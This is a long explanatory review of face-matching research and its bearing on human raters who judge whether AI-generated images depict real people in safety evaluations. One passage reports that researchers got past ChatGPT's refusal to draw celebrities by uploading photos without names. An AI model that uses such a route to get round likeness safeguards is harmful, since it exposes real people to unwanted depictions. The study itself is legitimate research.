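| | Leans towards "same" | Leans towards "different" |
|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted | 95% | 66% |
| Lookalikes accepted | 47% | 10% |
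| Overall accuracy, half the pairs matching | 74% | 78% |

The first worker accepts nearly half of the lookalikes, and the second misses a third of the true matches. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would think the two workers were interchangeable.

A person's bias toward answering "same" or "different" also changes with the conditions. Summarising earlier experiments, Fysh and Bindemann report that people get worse at rejecting mismatches over long sessions, while their accuracy on matches stays largely stable. Time pressure, lack of sleep and a passport-style frame around one of the faces also impair performance especially on mismatches. Blurred or otherwise degraded pictures mainly cause people to miss true matches. Someone labelling hundreds of pictures in a hurry is working under several of the conditions that make people accept wrong faces.

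### When mismatches are rare

In most laboratory tests, half of the pairs show the same person, but at a border almost all of them do, and people may stop looking for mismatches. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, compared viewers who saw mismatches in 10% of pairs with viewers who saw them in 50%. The photographs in each pair were taken about a year and a half apart on average. Viewers missed a larger share of the mismatches when these were rare, even when they could correct their answers, had to say how certain they were, or could take a second look.

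Papesh and other colleagues found the effect again in 2018, but it has not appeared in every experiment. In *Finding needles in haystacks* (2010), Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell found that viewers detected mismatches about as well when they were rare as when they were common. The effect may depend on how difficult the pairs are, since a viewer who can plainly see two different people has less need to rely on expectations.

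The long Kent test also makes mismatches rare, with only 20 among its 220 pairs. Fysh and colleagues told participants that mismatches would be less frequent than matches, but not how much less. A participant who answered "same" to every pair would score 91% without detecting a single mismatch. Because each mismatch is worth five percentage points of a person's mismatch score, the test gives only a rough measure of the ability to detect mismatches, which matters most at a border.

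In a safety test, whether matches or mismatches are rare depends on the system. If an unfiltered model draws the actor well, nearly every picture will show him, and raters may mistakenly accept the occasional picture that doesn't. If a filter works well, few of the pictures that get past it will show him. Raters might then come to expect strangers and miss some of the pictures that do show him, which are the filter's failures. This second case is an extrapolation, because these experiments made mismatches rare, not matches.

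### How far apart raters are

Lander, Bruce and Bindemann (2018), in *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, call differences between people one of the largest documented sources of error in face matching. They cite scores from 53% to 100% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test (GFMT). Other samples had similar ranges. McCaffery, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Individual differences in face identity processing*, tested 107 adults, nearly all of them members of the public, who scored from 47.5% to 100%, with an average of 81%. The students in the study by Noyes and colleagues scored from 55% to 100%. On a much harder screening test described in *UNSW Face Test*, 22,776 people tested online scored from 40.8% to 93.3%.

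Some of the lowest scores must reflect boredom or random clicking. White and colleagues recruited 153 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and removed ten for scoring below chance on the GFMT2. The remaining scores still ranged from 55% to 97.5%. Researchers also use Mechanical Turk to buy labels for training and testing AI systems. An evaluator who hires there without a screening test will also get inattentive workers, whose labels will count as much as anyone else's.

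If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six would score below 65% on the GFMT2. A panel of three untested raters would then have roughly a 40% chance of including at least one person who scores that low.

These differences persist over time. When the workers retook the test a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.77, and White and Burton give 0.7 or more as typical for face identification tests. At 0.77, a score still has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the test can distinguish a rater who scores 60% from one who scores 85%, but not one who scores 74% from one who scores 78%.

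*Investigating the stability of individual differences* (2025) casts more doubt on how stable face recognition ability is. People took two tasks with the same structure and similar pictures, and about 16.7% of them had scores more than one standard deviation apart. This doesn't necessarily indicate serious instability, since two tests with a correlation of 0.77 would produce a gap that large in about 14% of people. People at the extremes were also more stable than those in the middle, which helps an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid very poor raters.

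Skill at one face task carries over only partly to another. Face memory and face matching scores usually correlate at 0.5 to 0.7, according to White and Burton, and McCaffery and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 and 0.50. At 0.5, the two tests share a quarter of their variance. Someone with an excellent memory for faces may therefore be well suited to a naming task but mediocre at comparing an output with a reference photo. Fysh and colleagues gave 146 people four matching tests and two memory tests and found that a top score on one test poorly predicted a top score on the others, even among the matching tests.

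Hiring intelligent people would not ensure accurate face matching, since IQ explains only 3% or 4% of the variation in face identification, according to the studies that Lander and colleagues review. People who match faces well may not be much better at matching bodies or movement. Noyes and colleagues sorted students into three groups by GFMT score and had them match photos of bodies with the faces covered, as well as moving dots that recorded how people walked or jumped. Average scores suggested that good face matchers were better at everything, but individual results for bodies and movement overlapped so much that the researchers considered this conclusion misleading. Body and movement may also identify somebody in a face swap or a generated video, so a face test measures only part of what the rater has to do.

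People's estimates of their own ability are a poor guide to who matches faces well. McCaffery and colleagues had students estimate how well they would match unfamiliar faces before taking the GFMT. Among the 34 with complete answers, the correlation between estimate and score was 0.01. With so few people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3, which would still be weak. The students were better at judging how well they recognised celebrities from childhood photos, with a correlation of 0.42. In the wider literature, White and Burton report correlations of 0.14 to 0.52 between questionnaires and test scores, and *Detecting Superior Face Recognition Skills in a Large Sample* also concludes that people have limited insight into their ability.

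People may overestimate their ability to match strangers' faces because they recognise friends and colleagues all day with hardly any mistakes. White and colleagues suggest that even passport officers may not realise how difficult matching strangers' faces is. A rater who says he is sure that the picture doesn't show the actor may have no better grounds for his confidence than his experience with familiar faces.

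### From photographs to generated faces

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs of real people. Research on synthetic faces has mostly tested whether viewers can tell them apart from photographs. Very few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, have had people match a generated face with a photo of a real person. The closest evidence is the 2021 avatar experiment, but its avatars were made from 3D scans of the sitters, which an image generator doesn't have.

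The differences between raters probably carry over to generated pictures. A person who tends to answer "same" with photographs has no obvious reason to stop when one of the pictures is synthetic, and a person who can't tell a change of camera from a change of face will have the same trouble with a generated portrait. The average error rate is much less likely to carry over, because generated pictures change the task in at least two ways.

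Image generators add a source of variation that cameras don't. If two photographs differ clearly in eye spacing, and pose and lens can't explain it, that is good evidence that they show different people. In a generated picture, the same difference might only mean that the model drew the person badly. Raters who allow for bad drawing will more often accept generic faces, while those who don't will reject recognisable likenesses. Evaluators could reduce this disagreement by telling raters whether to allow for bad drawing, but they would first have to choose a definition of likeness.

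The wrong faces are also likely to be harder to reject than those in the passport study, where the impostors were the most similar students available in a small group. A model that has received the actor's name may produce a face that isn't quite his but has his jaw, hairline and expression, and so resembles him more than most real strangers would. Some newer photographic tests approach this difficulty. *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures* describes one of them, the Oxford Face Matching Test, which has 100 matching and 100 mismatching pairs. Its designers made the two groups overlap in similarity, so some pictures of one person look less alike than some pictures of two different people.

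A direct experiment with volunteers would not be hard to run. Researchers could generate portraits from each volunteer's photos, pair some with a new photograph of the same volunteer and others with a photograph of a lookalike, and count how often raters miss a true match or accept a lookalike. They would know the correct answer for each pair because they would know whose photos had gone into each portrait. They could also show the portraits to the volunteers' friends, to separate the raters' mistakes from the generator's.

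## What changes when the rater already knows the face?

A rater who knows the actor well may be able to tell whether he is the man in handcuffs without looking at the reference photo. Psychologists call a face familiar when the viewer knows it from many varied encounters, in person or in the media. Familiarity can let almost everybody succeed at a task that nobody gets right with an unfamiliar face.

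### Forty photographs of two women

The clearest demonstration is a card-sorting experiment in *Variability in photos of the same face* (2011). Jenkins, White and colleagues searched Google Images for two Dutch celebrities, Chantal Janzen and Bridget Maasland, and kept the first 20 photos of each that were large enough, showed her roughly from the front and had nothing covering her face. They printed the 40 photos in greyscale on small cards, shuffled them and asked 20 British students, who knew neither woman, to group the photos by person. The students had no time limit, could make as many piles as they liked and weren't told how many people the photos showed.

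The students should have made two piles, one for each woman. They made a median of 7.5, most commonly nine, and the range was 3 to 16, so none of them got it right. On average, each student made the mistake of putting both women in the same pile less than once. Nearly all their errors came from treating one woman as several people.

Jenkins and colleagues then gave the task to 20 Dutch volunteers who knew both faces. Almost all sorted the cards perfectly. The median number of piles was two, and the highest was five. The photos therefore contained enough information to identify both women, and the British students had failed because they didn't know the faces.

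An evaluator who bought labels for these photos in both countries would end up with two different reference standards for the same 40 files. For example, a viewer who split each woman's 20 photos into four piles of five would put together only 40 of the 190 possible pairs for each woman, in effect answering "different people" to 79% of the true matches. Real piles were probably uneven, which would make that figure somewhat lower. A Dutch viewer who made two piles, one for each woman, in effect answered "same person" to all the true matches.

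Strangers do not always mistake one person for several. In some of the matching tests described earlier, viewers leaned towards answering "same person", and lookalikes caused many of the mistakes. The sorting task used a wide range of ordinary photos of only two women, so viewers had many more chances to split one woman into several people than to merge the two. When the outputs being evaluated vary widely in lighting, pose and styling, raters who don't know the face will probably miss true matches.

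The instructions also matter. Kramer, Manesi and colleagues report in *Familiarity and within-person facial variability* that people who don't know the faces often sort the cards perfectly once they are told there are only two identities. They then know how much variation to tolerate. A rater comparing one reference photo with one generated picture doesn't have that information.

### What it means to know a face

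The British students could see the same details as the Dutch volunteers, but they didn't know how each woman's appearance varies. *Are We Face Experts?* (Young and Burton, 2018) describes research that measured this kind of variation with principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces a large set of pictures to the main ways in which they differ. Researchers usually apply it to photos of many people to find out how faces differ, but applying it to many photos of one person shows how that person's face changes from picture to picture. The results are evidence that each face varies partly in its own way. To use an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *A Change of Face*, years of seeing Brad Pitt in films therefore help someone recognise a bad photo of him, but not a bad photo of anyone else.

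Familiarity also extends only to the range of appearances the viewer has seen. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a colleague may know only how you look as an adult, an old classmate only how you looked as a child, and your parents both. Image generators can easily produce faces outside this range. A user can ask for the actor at eight or eighty, and a fan who would recognise him instantly in an ordinary photo may then do little better than a stranger.

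Familiarity comes in degrees. In another experiment, Jenkins and colleagues showed 20 British students 12 photos of each of 40 celebrities, with the name on the screen, and asked how good a likeness each photo was, from 1 to 7. Students skipped anyone they didn't know. Celebrities known to more of the students got higher average ratings from those who knew them, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 40 people. The researchers conclude that viewers accept a wider range of pictures as they get to know a face. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because each celebrity had different photos and the most famous people may have better ones. But the conclusion fits the sorting results, where the viewers who knew the faces accepted all 20 photos as the same woman.

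Raters who already know a face may be poor judges of likeness. British passport rules required someone who had known the applicant for at least two years to certify that the photo was a true likeness. Jenkins and colleagues object that almost any photo will look like the applicant to such a person. An evaluator who asks devoted fans how closely a generated picture resembles an actor could have the same problem. The fans may give high ratings to both good and mediocre pictures, even though they are excellent at recognizing the actor.

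Psychologists have also long thought that people rely on different parts of a face once they know it. In the usual account, viewers recognise familiar people mainly by the inner features (eyes, nose and mouth), whereas hair and face outline matter just as much for strangers. Kramer, Manesi and colleagues tested this by repeating the card task with the same two Dutch women and cropping some of the packs. They scored each person's sorting with d′, the measure of how well someone tells cases apart:

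| What the cards showed | Viewers who knew both women | Viewers who knew neither |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 5.59 | 2.10 |
| Inner features only | 5.24 | 1.93 |
| Hair and outline only | 1.80 | 0.77 |

Viewers did nearly as well from the inner features as from the whole face, whether or not they knew the women. The usual account predicts this only for viewers who knew them. The researchers found the same pattern with the British television presenters Anthony McPartlin and Declan Donnelly, whom British students knew and Canadian students did not. In this task, at least, the inner features were more informative for everybody.

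These results are relevant to the face swap, in which the eyes, nose and mouth come from the donor and the hair and jaw from the woman in the original video. People who know the donor should usually recognise her. People who know only the other woman have much less information to recognise her by if they can see only the face, although 1.80 is still well above guessing. A rater's answer may therefore depend on which of the two women the rater knows.

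### Are people face experts?

Young and Burton argue that people are "familiar face experts", meaning that their expertise covers only faces they already know. Many psychologists instead describe ordinary adults as experts at recognising faces in general, since everyone gets so much practice. Young and Burton propose that expertise should rest on long experience, produce accurate answers and be largely automatic. Recognising a friend meets all three criteria. Matching two photos of a stranger draws on a lifetime of looking at faces, but it is neither accurate enough nor automatic.

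Rossion, in *Humans Are Visual Experts at Unfamiliar Face Recognition*, objects that this sets the wrong standard. Adults score around 83% on one difficult matching test, which looks poor only next to their nearly perfect scores with familiar faces, and impressive next to the scores of young children, monkeys, or people who have lost the ability to recognise faces after brain damage. Rossion also doubts that matching familiar faces and matching unfamiliar ones are the same task. Someone who knows George Clooney's face can match two very different photos of him by recognising him in each one separately, without comparing the two faces.

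Sunday and Gauthier (2018) use an analogy to make a similar objection in *Face Expertise for Unfamiliar Faces*. A violinist sounds less impressive sight-reading a new piece than playing one she has practised for years, but sight-reading is still a skill. They add that experience seems to affect how well people handle new faces. In several studies, people from small towns did worse than people from large ones on a test of learning unfamiliar faces, but not on a test of matching them.

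In a reply to Sunday and Gauthier, Young and Burton (2018) say they never claimed that people cannot identify strangers, only that people do it too poorly to be called experts. *Deep learning of shared perceptual representations for familiar and unfamiliar faces* (2021) combines parts of both positions, proposing that people bring substantial general skill to any face and that getting to know someone adds a learned link from what they see to that particular person.

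Much of this dispute is about a word. Neither side denies that people match familiar faces far more accurately than unfamiliar ones, which is the fact an evaluator most needs. But Rossion's point about George Clooney affects how an evaluator should interpret raters' answers. Suppose a fan of Clooney and a stranger to his face are shown a generated picture beside a reference photo and asked whether both show the same man. The stranger has to judge how alike the two pictures are. The fan may just recognise Clooney in the generated picture and ignore the photo, in which case she is doing a naming task. Her answer is then evidence about whether people would recognise him, which is what matters for harm to his reputation, while the stranger's is evidence about resemblance. An average of the two is hard to interpret.

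### Misjudging what strangers can see

People who know a face tend to think that everyone finds it easy to match. In *Viewers base estimates of face matching accuracy on their own familiarity*, Ritchie, Smith and colleagues (2015) collected photos of 16 minor British celebrities and 16 minor Australian ones. They showed 30 people in each country 32 pairs of faces, half of them matching, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After every pair, participants also estimated how many people out of 100 would get it right.

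As expected, both groups did much better with celebrities from their own country. The British participants had a d′ of 2.15 for British faces and 1.35 for Australian ones, while the Australians had 2.32 for Australian faces and 1.15 for British ones. For a viewer who favours neither answer, those scores correspond to roughly 86% and 75% correct for the British group, and 88% and 72% for the Australians. Each set of faces was easier for one group and harder for the other, so differences between the sets don't explain the result.

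The estimates were less consistent. Half of the participants predicted the scores of "passport controllers" and expected them to do better on faces that the participants themselves knew. This could have been reasonable if they were imagining officers from their own country, who would know the same celebrities. The other half predicted the scores of "students in Germany" and showed no such bias. Ritchie and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 20 British participants, half of whom made predictions about passport controllers in Germany and half about students in Germany. This time both groups expected higher scores for the faces they knew, although Germans would be unlikely to know minor British celebrities.

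The researchers could not explain why the predictions about German students had changed. In two further experiments, they asked only about the general public. Younger and older adults each expected the public to do better with the celebrities of their own generation. University staff and students in Aberdeen made the same mistake about photos of their own university's staff, while a similar tendency in Glasgow just missed statistical significance. The bias therefore appeared in most conditions but not all. Zhou and Jenkins describe it as egocentric, because viewers judge other people's perception from their own point of view. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that people judge how difficult a match is by how much effort it takes them.

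Knowing the faces can mislead the person who designs an evaluation. Suppose she works in California and lists 50 public figures, naturally choosing people whose faces she knows. She and two colleagues label a trial batch and agree on almost everything, so she concludes that the task is too easy to need a check on the raters' accuracy. She then sends the remaining pictures to contractors in another country, some of whom have never seen half of the people on the list.

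When contractors' labels disagree with those of a researcher who knows the celebrity's face, she may put it down to carelessness. If she mixes in some pictures she finds obvious to catch inattentive workers, she will unknowingly dismiss careful people who don't know the celebrity and keep those who do. Reminding herself that the contractors live elsewhere might not help much. Ritchie and colleagues told participants that the other viewers were in Germany, and participants still overestimated how well those viewers would match faces that the participants themselves knew. It would be safer to ask each contractor which people on the list they know, and to measure accuracy separately for known and unknown faces.

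### Knowing the face and spotting the fake

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that being a fan of an actor gives a person only a small advantage, and sometimes none, in noticing that a picture of the actor is artificial.

The researchers made the AI pictures with ChatGPT, which at the time used DALL·E to generate images. In the first experiment, 110 people saw real photos of unknown people mixed with pictures of invented people that ChatGPT had made to match those photos. For the other three experiments, the researchers uploaded photos of 100 internationally famous people, mostly Hollywood actors, and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. ChatGPT refused to draw celebrities by name, so the researchers left the names out. It still refused a few of the uploaded photos, including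 one of Tom Hanks, so they replaced those people with others. They also adjusted the colour, contrast and sharpness of the AI pictures to match the real photos, so that participants could not use picture quality to tell them apart.

Participants in the celebrity experiments rated how well they had known each face beforehand, from 1 to 7. The last two columns below give the researchers' estimates of accuracy at ratings of 1 and 7.

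| Task | Viewers | Correct overall | Accuracy when the picture was AI-generated, least to most familiar | Accuracy when every picture was real, least to most familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unknown face: real or AI? | 110 | 43% (chance 50%) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 2. Celebrity: real or AI? | 115 | 52% (chance 50%) | 34% to 29% | 59% to 79% |
| 3. As 2, beside two photos labelled as real | 127 | 58% (chance 50%) | 55% to 57% | 55% to 69% |
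| 4. Three pictures of a celebrity: which is AI, if any? | 120 | 41% (chance 25%) | 22% to 31% | 44% to 55% |

In the second experiment, familiarity made people better at accepting real photos but, if anything, slightly worse at catching AI pictures. People who didn't know the celebrity called 66% of the AI pictures real, compared with 71% for people who knew the celebrity very well. Much of the change was therefore a greater willingness to answer "real photo". Familiarity did make people a little better at telling the two apart, since their acceptance of real photos rose by more than their acceptance of AI pictures, but this improvement would be a poor basis for a detection system.

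The two labelled photos in the third experiment helped more than familiarity did. People were about 1.76 times as likely to identify an AI picture correctly as they were in the second experiment. The fourth experiment had no labels, and people found the AI picture only 33% of the time when there was one. Familiarity helped most clearly in this experiment, but even people who knew the celebrity very well found the AI picture in fewer than a third of cases.

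These experiments tested realism, not identity. Raters judged whether a picture was a real photo or a computer-generated image of a celebrity such as Paul Rudd. They didn't have to work out who the person was, because both possible answers described the picture as being of that celebrity. The result is therefore no reason to doubt a fan's answer to "is it him?". Familiarity did help with that kind of question in the avatar experiment by Fysh and colleagues.

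A fan has learned to disregard differences between pictures of the actor. This may help her recognize him, but Kramer and colleagues suggest that it could cancel out any advantage she has in noticing that an AI picture is slightly wrong. If so, she might also accept the man in handcuffs as the actor despite the wrong eyes. Or she might reject him at once because she knows the actor's eyes so well. Kramer and colleagues cite studies in which viewers noticed even small changes to familiar faces, and others in which familiarity did not make viewers more sensitive to such changes. The evidence is therefore mixed for poor likenesses, the cases in which an evaluator most needs a reliable label.

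How often people can spot AI faces also depends on the pictures. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 54 people saw unknown faces, cropped to the inner features and converted to greyscale, and correctly classified about 65% of both the real and the AI faces. The AI faces came from a commercial website and had neutral expressions, and most participants said they had looked at things like skin texture. Videos may be easier still, as Kramer and colleagues note that familiarity has helped more in research on deepfake videos, perhaps because voice and lip movements provide additional clues. But their still pictures came from a system that OpenAI has since replaced with more realistic ones, so fans probably do no better with current pictures.

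### Fame by country and by age

If knowing a face makes such a difference to judging identity, an evaluator could try to hire only raters who know the people in the test. Whether that is practical depends on how widely each person is known. In the first experiment by Ritchie and colleagues, British participants knew on average 13 of the 16 British celebrities and one of the 16 Australians, while Australian participants knew 13 of their own and two of the British. This is an extreme case. The researchers deliberately chose people who were famous in only one country, so the results can't be used to estimate how local fame usually is.

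People in other countries recognize international stars better, but not perfectly. Kolanović and Stantić (2026), in *Globally famous, locally recognized*, gave Croatian adults a widely used English-language test with 55 faces of politicians, athletes, actors and other public figures. The researchers translated the instructions but kept all the faces. Participants saw each face in black and white, without any context, and typed the person's name or another identifying detail. Afterwards, they read a list of the 55 names and marked the people they knew.

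The 111 students (average age 21) knew 41.6 of the 55 names on average and had recognised 79% of the faces belonging to those names. The 110 older adults (average age 47) knew 45.1 names and had recognised 75% of the faces. Multiplying these averages suggests that each group identified roughly 60% of the 55 faces. Even a panel that has heard of everyone on a list will therefore miss some of the faces, so asking raters whether they know a name is not enough to establish that they recognise the face. Individuals also varied widely. One student knew only 11 of the names, and one older participant recognised fewer than 4% of the faces he or she claimed to know.

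The older group knew more names even though the test was designed for college students. Kolanović and Stantić think this is because the test is about 15 years old, so its celebrities were most prominent when these participants were younger. They conclude that any such test probably needs regular updating. Researchers have made separate versions for Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Greece, and the English test has gone through several editions. A fixed set of celebrities in a safety benchmark would become dated in the same way. If an evaluator had students label the output pictures in 2026 and new students label the same pictures in 2036, the measured failure rate could change.

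Even raters from a celebrity's own country may not know the face, so hiring by country solves only part of the problem. When Kramer, Manesi and colleagues repeated the card task at a university in Amsterdam, they had to exclude 22 of their 82 volunteers because they did not know one or both of the two Dutch celebrities. In the experiment by Ritchie and colleagues that compared generations, all the celebrities and participants were in Britain, yet both age groups matched the faces of their own generation's celebrities more accurately.

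### How many faces can a panel name?

The number of people any rater can know is also limited. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) estimated this number for 25 students at two Scottish universities. Participants spent an hour listing people they knew personally, then another hour listing famous people whose faces they knew. They listed 362 and 290 on average. They were slowing down steadily but had not run out, so the researchers extended the trend until the rate reached zero, which gave estimates of 549 and 395.

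People recognise many faces they would never think to list. To correct for this, the researchers showed participants two photos each of 3,441 public figures and counted a face as known only if the participant recognised it in both. Participants recognised 4.62 times as many of these public figures as they had listed. Scaling up the lists by this ratio gave about 4,240 faces per person, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000, with a range of 1,000 to 10,000. The figure is rough because it rests on the assumption that people forget to list acquaintances at the same rate as celebrities, and because it comes from a small group of students.

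The recognition test is more directly useful to an evaluator. On average, participants knew 775 of the 3,441 public figures, or about 23%. If five such raters knew faces independently of one another, 28% of the list would still be unknown to all of them (0.775 to the fifth power). The true share would be larger, because people tend to know the same stars and not know the same minor politicians. Participants recognised about 1,150 to 1,200 figures in each of the two sets of photos, but roughly a third of those dropped out when the researchers counted only figures recognised in both. Some of the extra answers were probably mistakes, but others may have been for faces that participants knew only slightly and could recognise in one picture but not in another.

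Developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty with recognising faces, affects about 2% to 3% of people, according to research that Kolanović and Stantić cite. In *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, a survey of people with the condition, the median participant could reliably recognise seven people out of context. An unscreened panel may include raters with the condition, who would contribute almost nothing to a naming task even if they had seen many films.

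### People no panel knows

When a photo shows a private individual, it hardly matters how many faces the raters know. Even if a thousand raters each knew 5,000 faces with no overlap, together they would know five million people, less than 0.1% of the world's population. The colleague in the holiday photo would almost certainly not be among them.

Private people's faces are usually known only to very small circles. In their last experiment, Ritchie and colleagues used the faces of 16 staff members from the University of Aberdeen and 16 from the University of Glasgow. Participants in Aberdeen knew 15 of the 16 Aberdeen faces but only one from Glasgow, and participants in Glasgow knew 13 of their own and one from Aberdeen. Even people who work at the same place may not know each other's faces. The university staff who matched avatars with photographs for Fysh and colleagues knew 39.5 of the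 120 people on average, and none knew more than 61.

A hired rater is therefore almost always a stranger to the private person in a picture, and an evaluator can't realistically ask that person's friends about a sexual image instead. This is one reason why an audit of images found online may fail to count private victims.

Testing with celebrities would give evaluators much better labels, but the results might not apply to private people. Kramer and colleagues expect image generators to draw the most famous people best, because their photos are so common in the training data. A filter that relies on a model's knowledge of famous faces would also work best on those people. A test with celebrities could therefore show that a filter reliably blocks pictures of Paul Rudd without showing whether it would protect the woman in the holiday photo.

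## Do raters make more errors with some demographic groups than with others?

People usually make more errors with faces from racial groups other than their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. A rater's labels can therefore be fairly accurate for one half of a test set and noticeably worse for the other, and the evaluator may mistake the difference for a property of the filter.

### Memory tests

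Most of the evidence comes from memory tests. In a typical experiment, people look at a series of faces for a few seconds each and, a couple of minutes later, try to pick them out from a mixture of old and new faces. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined the results of 39 research articles with nearly 5,000 participants. The odds of recognising a face they had seen were 1.4 times as high for own-race faces (a difference of 0.24 standard deviations), and the odds of wrongly claiming to have seen a new face were 1.56 times as high for other-race faces (0.39 standard deviations). Participants also needed less evidence before calling an other-race face familiar.

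The gap in false alarms came mostly from White participants, whose gap was 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for Black participants. The two groups had almost the same gap in hits.

A newer meta-analysis by Lee and Penrod (2022) covers 24,937 participants. *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*, by Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, reports that the meta-analysis found an effect of about the same size, again larger among White participants. Some combinations of viewer and face showed no reliable effect. For example, Asian participants did not do significantly worse with Hispanic faces than with Asian ones. Töredi and colleagues suspect that the effect looks more universal than it is because so many experiments have tested a country's majority group on minority faces.

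### Matching and sorting

A rater who compares an output with a reference photo doesn't have to remember a face, but the effect also appears in matching tasks like this, in a somewhat different form. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, gave 70 Asian and 70 White participants in Britain three sets of 90 face pairs, one set each of Asian, Black and White faces. Half of the pairs in each set showed the same person.

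| Faces | Viewers | Same person, correctly accepted | Different people, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Asian | 68% | 25% |
| Asian | White | 58% | 37% |
| White | White | 74% | 21% |
| White | Asian | 69% | 25% |
| Black | White | 69% | 21% |
| Black | Asian | 66% | 24% |

White viewers did clearly worse than Asian viewers with Asian faces, missing more true matches and accepting about 50% more false ones. Asian viewers had a smaller disadvantage with White faces, which was statistically significant only when Wang and colleagues combined matching and non-matching pairs into one score. White viewers did slightly better than Asian viewers with Black faces, though neither group included Black people. They may have seen more Black faces, or they may have been slightly better at the task in general. If they were better in general, the true other-race effect is larger than it looks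 for Asian faces and smaller than it looks for White faces.

In the memory tests, people were more inclined to call a face familiar when it was of another race. Wang and colleagues found no such shift in matching. Both groups of viewers answered "same person" to about 46% of the pairs, for both own-race and other-race faces. But with other-race faces, they were worse at telling pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people.

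*Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* reports a gap of similar size from a different part of the world. Its 52 participants were 83.5% accurate at matching Egyptian faces, which were of their own race, and 76% accurate at matching British faces. The other-race effect may account for only part of that gap, because the study had no British participants for comparison and some of the British photographs came from the internet and were probably harder to match.

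*The flip side of the other-race coin* found that people were more likely to mistake photographs of one person for several people when that person was of another race. Participants did the card-sorting task, in which 40 photographs show only two women, with women of their own race or another one. In the experiment that used ordinary women instead of celebrities, White participants made an average of 7.0 piles for White faces and 9.3 for East Asian faces. East Asian participants made 7.3 piles for East Asian faces and 10.4 for White ones. Neither group put the two women in the same pile more often when the women were of another race, contrary to the cliché that other-race faces "all look the same".

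Wang and colleagues found much the same in a sorting task. White viewers put two photos of the same person together 41% of the time if the person was White and 22% of the time if Asian. Asian viewers did so 50% of the time for Asian faces and 32% for White ones. In all four cases, viewers put photos of two different people together only 6% or 7% of the time.

Raters who don't know the person pictured already miss true matches when the photos vary, and raters from a different demographic group are therefore likely to miss even more. They will also accept more wrong faces when the photos are uniform portraits of people who resemble that person.

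### Experience or social categories?

Meissner and Brigham found little support for the idea that the faces of some groups are more alike than those of others. Measurements of Japanese, Black and White faces, for example, showed no difference between the groups in how much faces varied. Such a difference also wouldn't explain why Asian and White viewers each do better with their own group's faces.

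The leading explanation is that people see more faces of their own group and learn which features distinguish its members. Those features may be less useful for telling members of another group apart. Meissner and Brigham describe several findings that fit this explanation, including that children and adolescents in integrated neighbourhoods recognised other-race faces better than those in segregated ones. White basketball fans, who had spent years watching mostly Black players, also recognised Black faces better than White people who didn't follow the sport.

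The rival, social explanation is that when people see a member of another group, they notice the category and don't pay attention to what makes the person an individual. The best evidence comes from experiments that divided people into groups unrelated to race and still found a similar effect on face recognition. Experience with faces can't explain that result, because the faces didn't differ between the groups.

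Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two accounts. They reasoned that if people process own-race and other-race faces differently, skill with one should be only weakly related to skill with the other, and people should spend longer on own-race faces because they care more about them. Neither prediction held. Participants who did well with own-race faces tended to do well with other-race faces (correlations of 0.42 to 0.62), and they didn't consistently spend longer on own-race faces. Asian participants who had lived in Britain longer also had a smaller own-race advantage in matching, though not in sorting.

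This is decent evidence against a purely social account, but it doesn't rule out a social contribution. General ability or effort could produce a correlation even if people treated the two kinds of face differently. Participants in a matching test are also told to look carefully, which may remove a difference in attention that exists elsewhere. Some psychologists combine the accounts and argue that experience helps only people who are motivated to tell individuals apart. Töredi and colleagues add that members of a minority have more experience with majority faces and more reason to recognise them. That might explain why many experiments with non-White participants find no effect.

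It matters to an evaluator which account is right because they suggest different remedies. Better instructions might help if the cause is inattention, but if it is lack of experience, telling raters to try harder won't do much, and the evaluator needs raters who have spent years around people from the relevant group. Asking people about their experience is a poor way to find such raters, since self-reported contact with another group explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect in the meta-analyses. Racial attitudes explained essentially none of it, so a rater who makes these errors isn't necessarily prejudiced.

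People also tend to remember faces of their own age group better, although in meta-analyses this advantage is roughly half the size of the other-race effect. Women tend to remember women's faces better than men's, while men have little or no advantage with men's faces. These results also come mostly from memory tests, so it is unclear how much a rater's age or gender would matter when the rater compares two pictures side by side.

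### How much does a rater's group matter?

The other-race effect is modest compared with the difference between good and bad raters. If scores follow a bell curve, the gaps in Wang and colleagues' matching test mean that a randomly chosen White participant would outscore a randomly chosen Asian participant about 64% of the time on White faces, while the Asian participant would score higher about 83% of the time on Asian faces. A White rater with excellent general ability could therefore label Asian faces better than a mediocre Asian rater.

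Individual raters' biases are also hard to measure. Meissner and Brigham describe an experiment in which people took a face memory test twice, two days apart. Scores correlated across the two sessions at 0.56 for own-race faces and 0.44 for other-race faces, but the difference between the two scores, which measures a person's other-race effect, correlated at only 0.21. Evaluators therefore can't reliably identify unusually biased raters with a short test, though they can use one to find out who is good at the task.

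Familiarity affects face recognition more than race does. In *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021) tested Black and White students on the faces of Black and White celebrities and unknown people. The students were right about 94% of the time with faces they knew and 80% with faces they didn't, compared with 89% for own-race faces and 86% for other-race faces. This was a memory test that used the same photograph in both phases. Meissner and Brigham's analysis suggests that the race effect is larger when the photograph changes, but it would have to be several times larger to match the effect of familiarity.

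The students overestimated how much race affects other people's accuracy. They guessed that 79% of viewers of the same race as a face would get it right, compared with 65% of viewers of a different race. That is a gap of 14 points, but the real gap was 4. An evaluator with the same intuition might balance a panel by race but not check whether anyone on it knows the celebrities.

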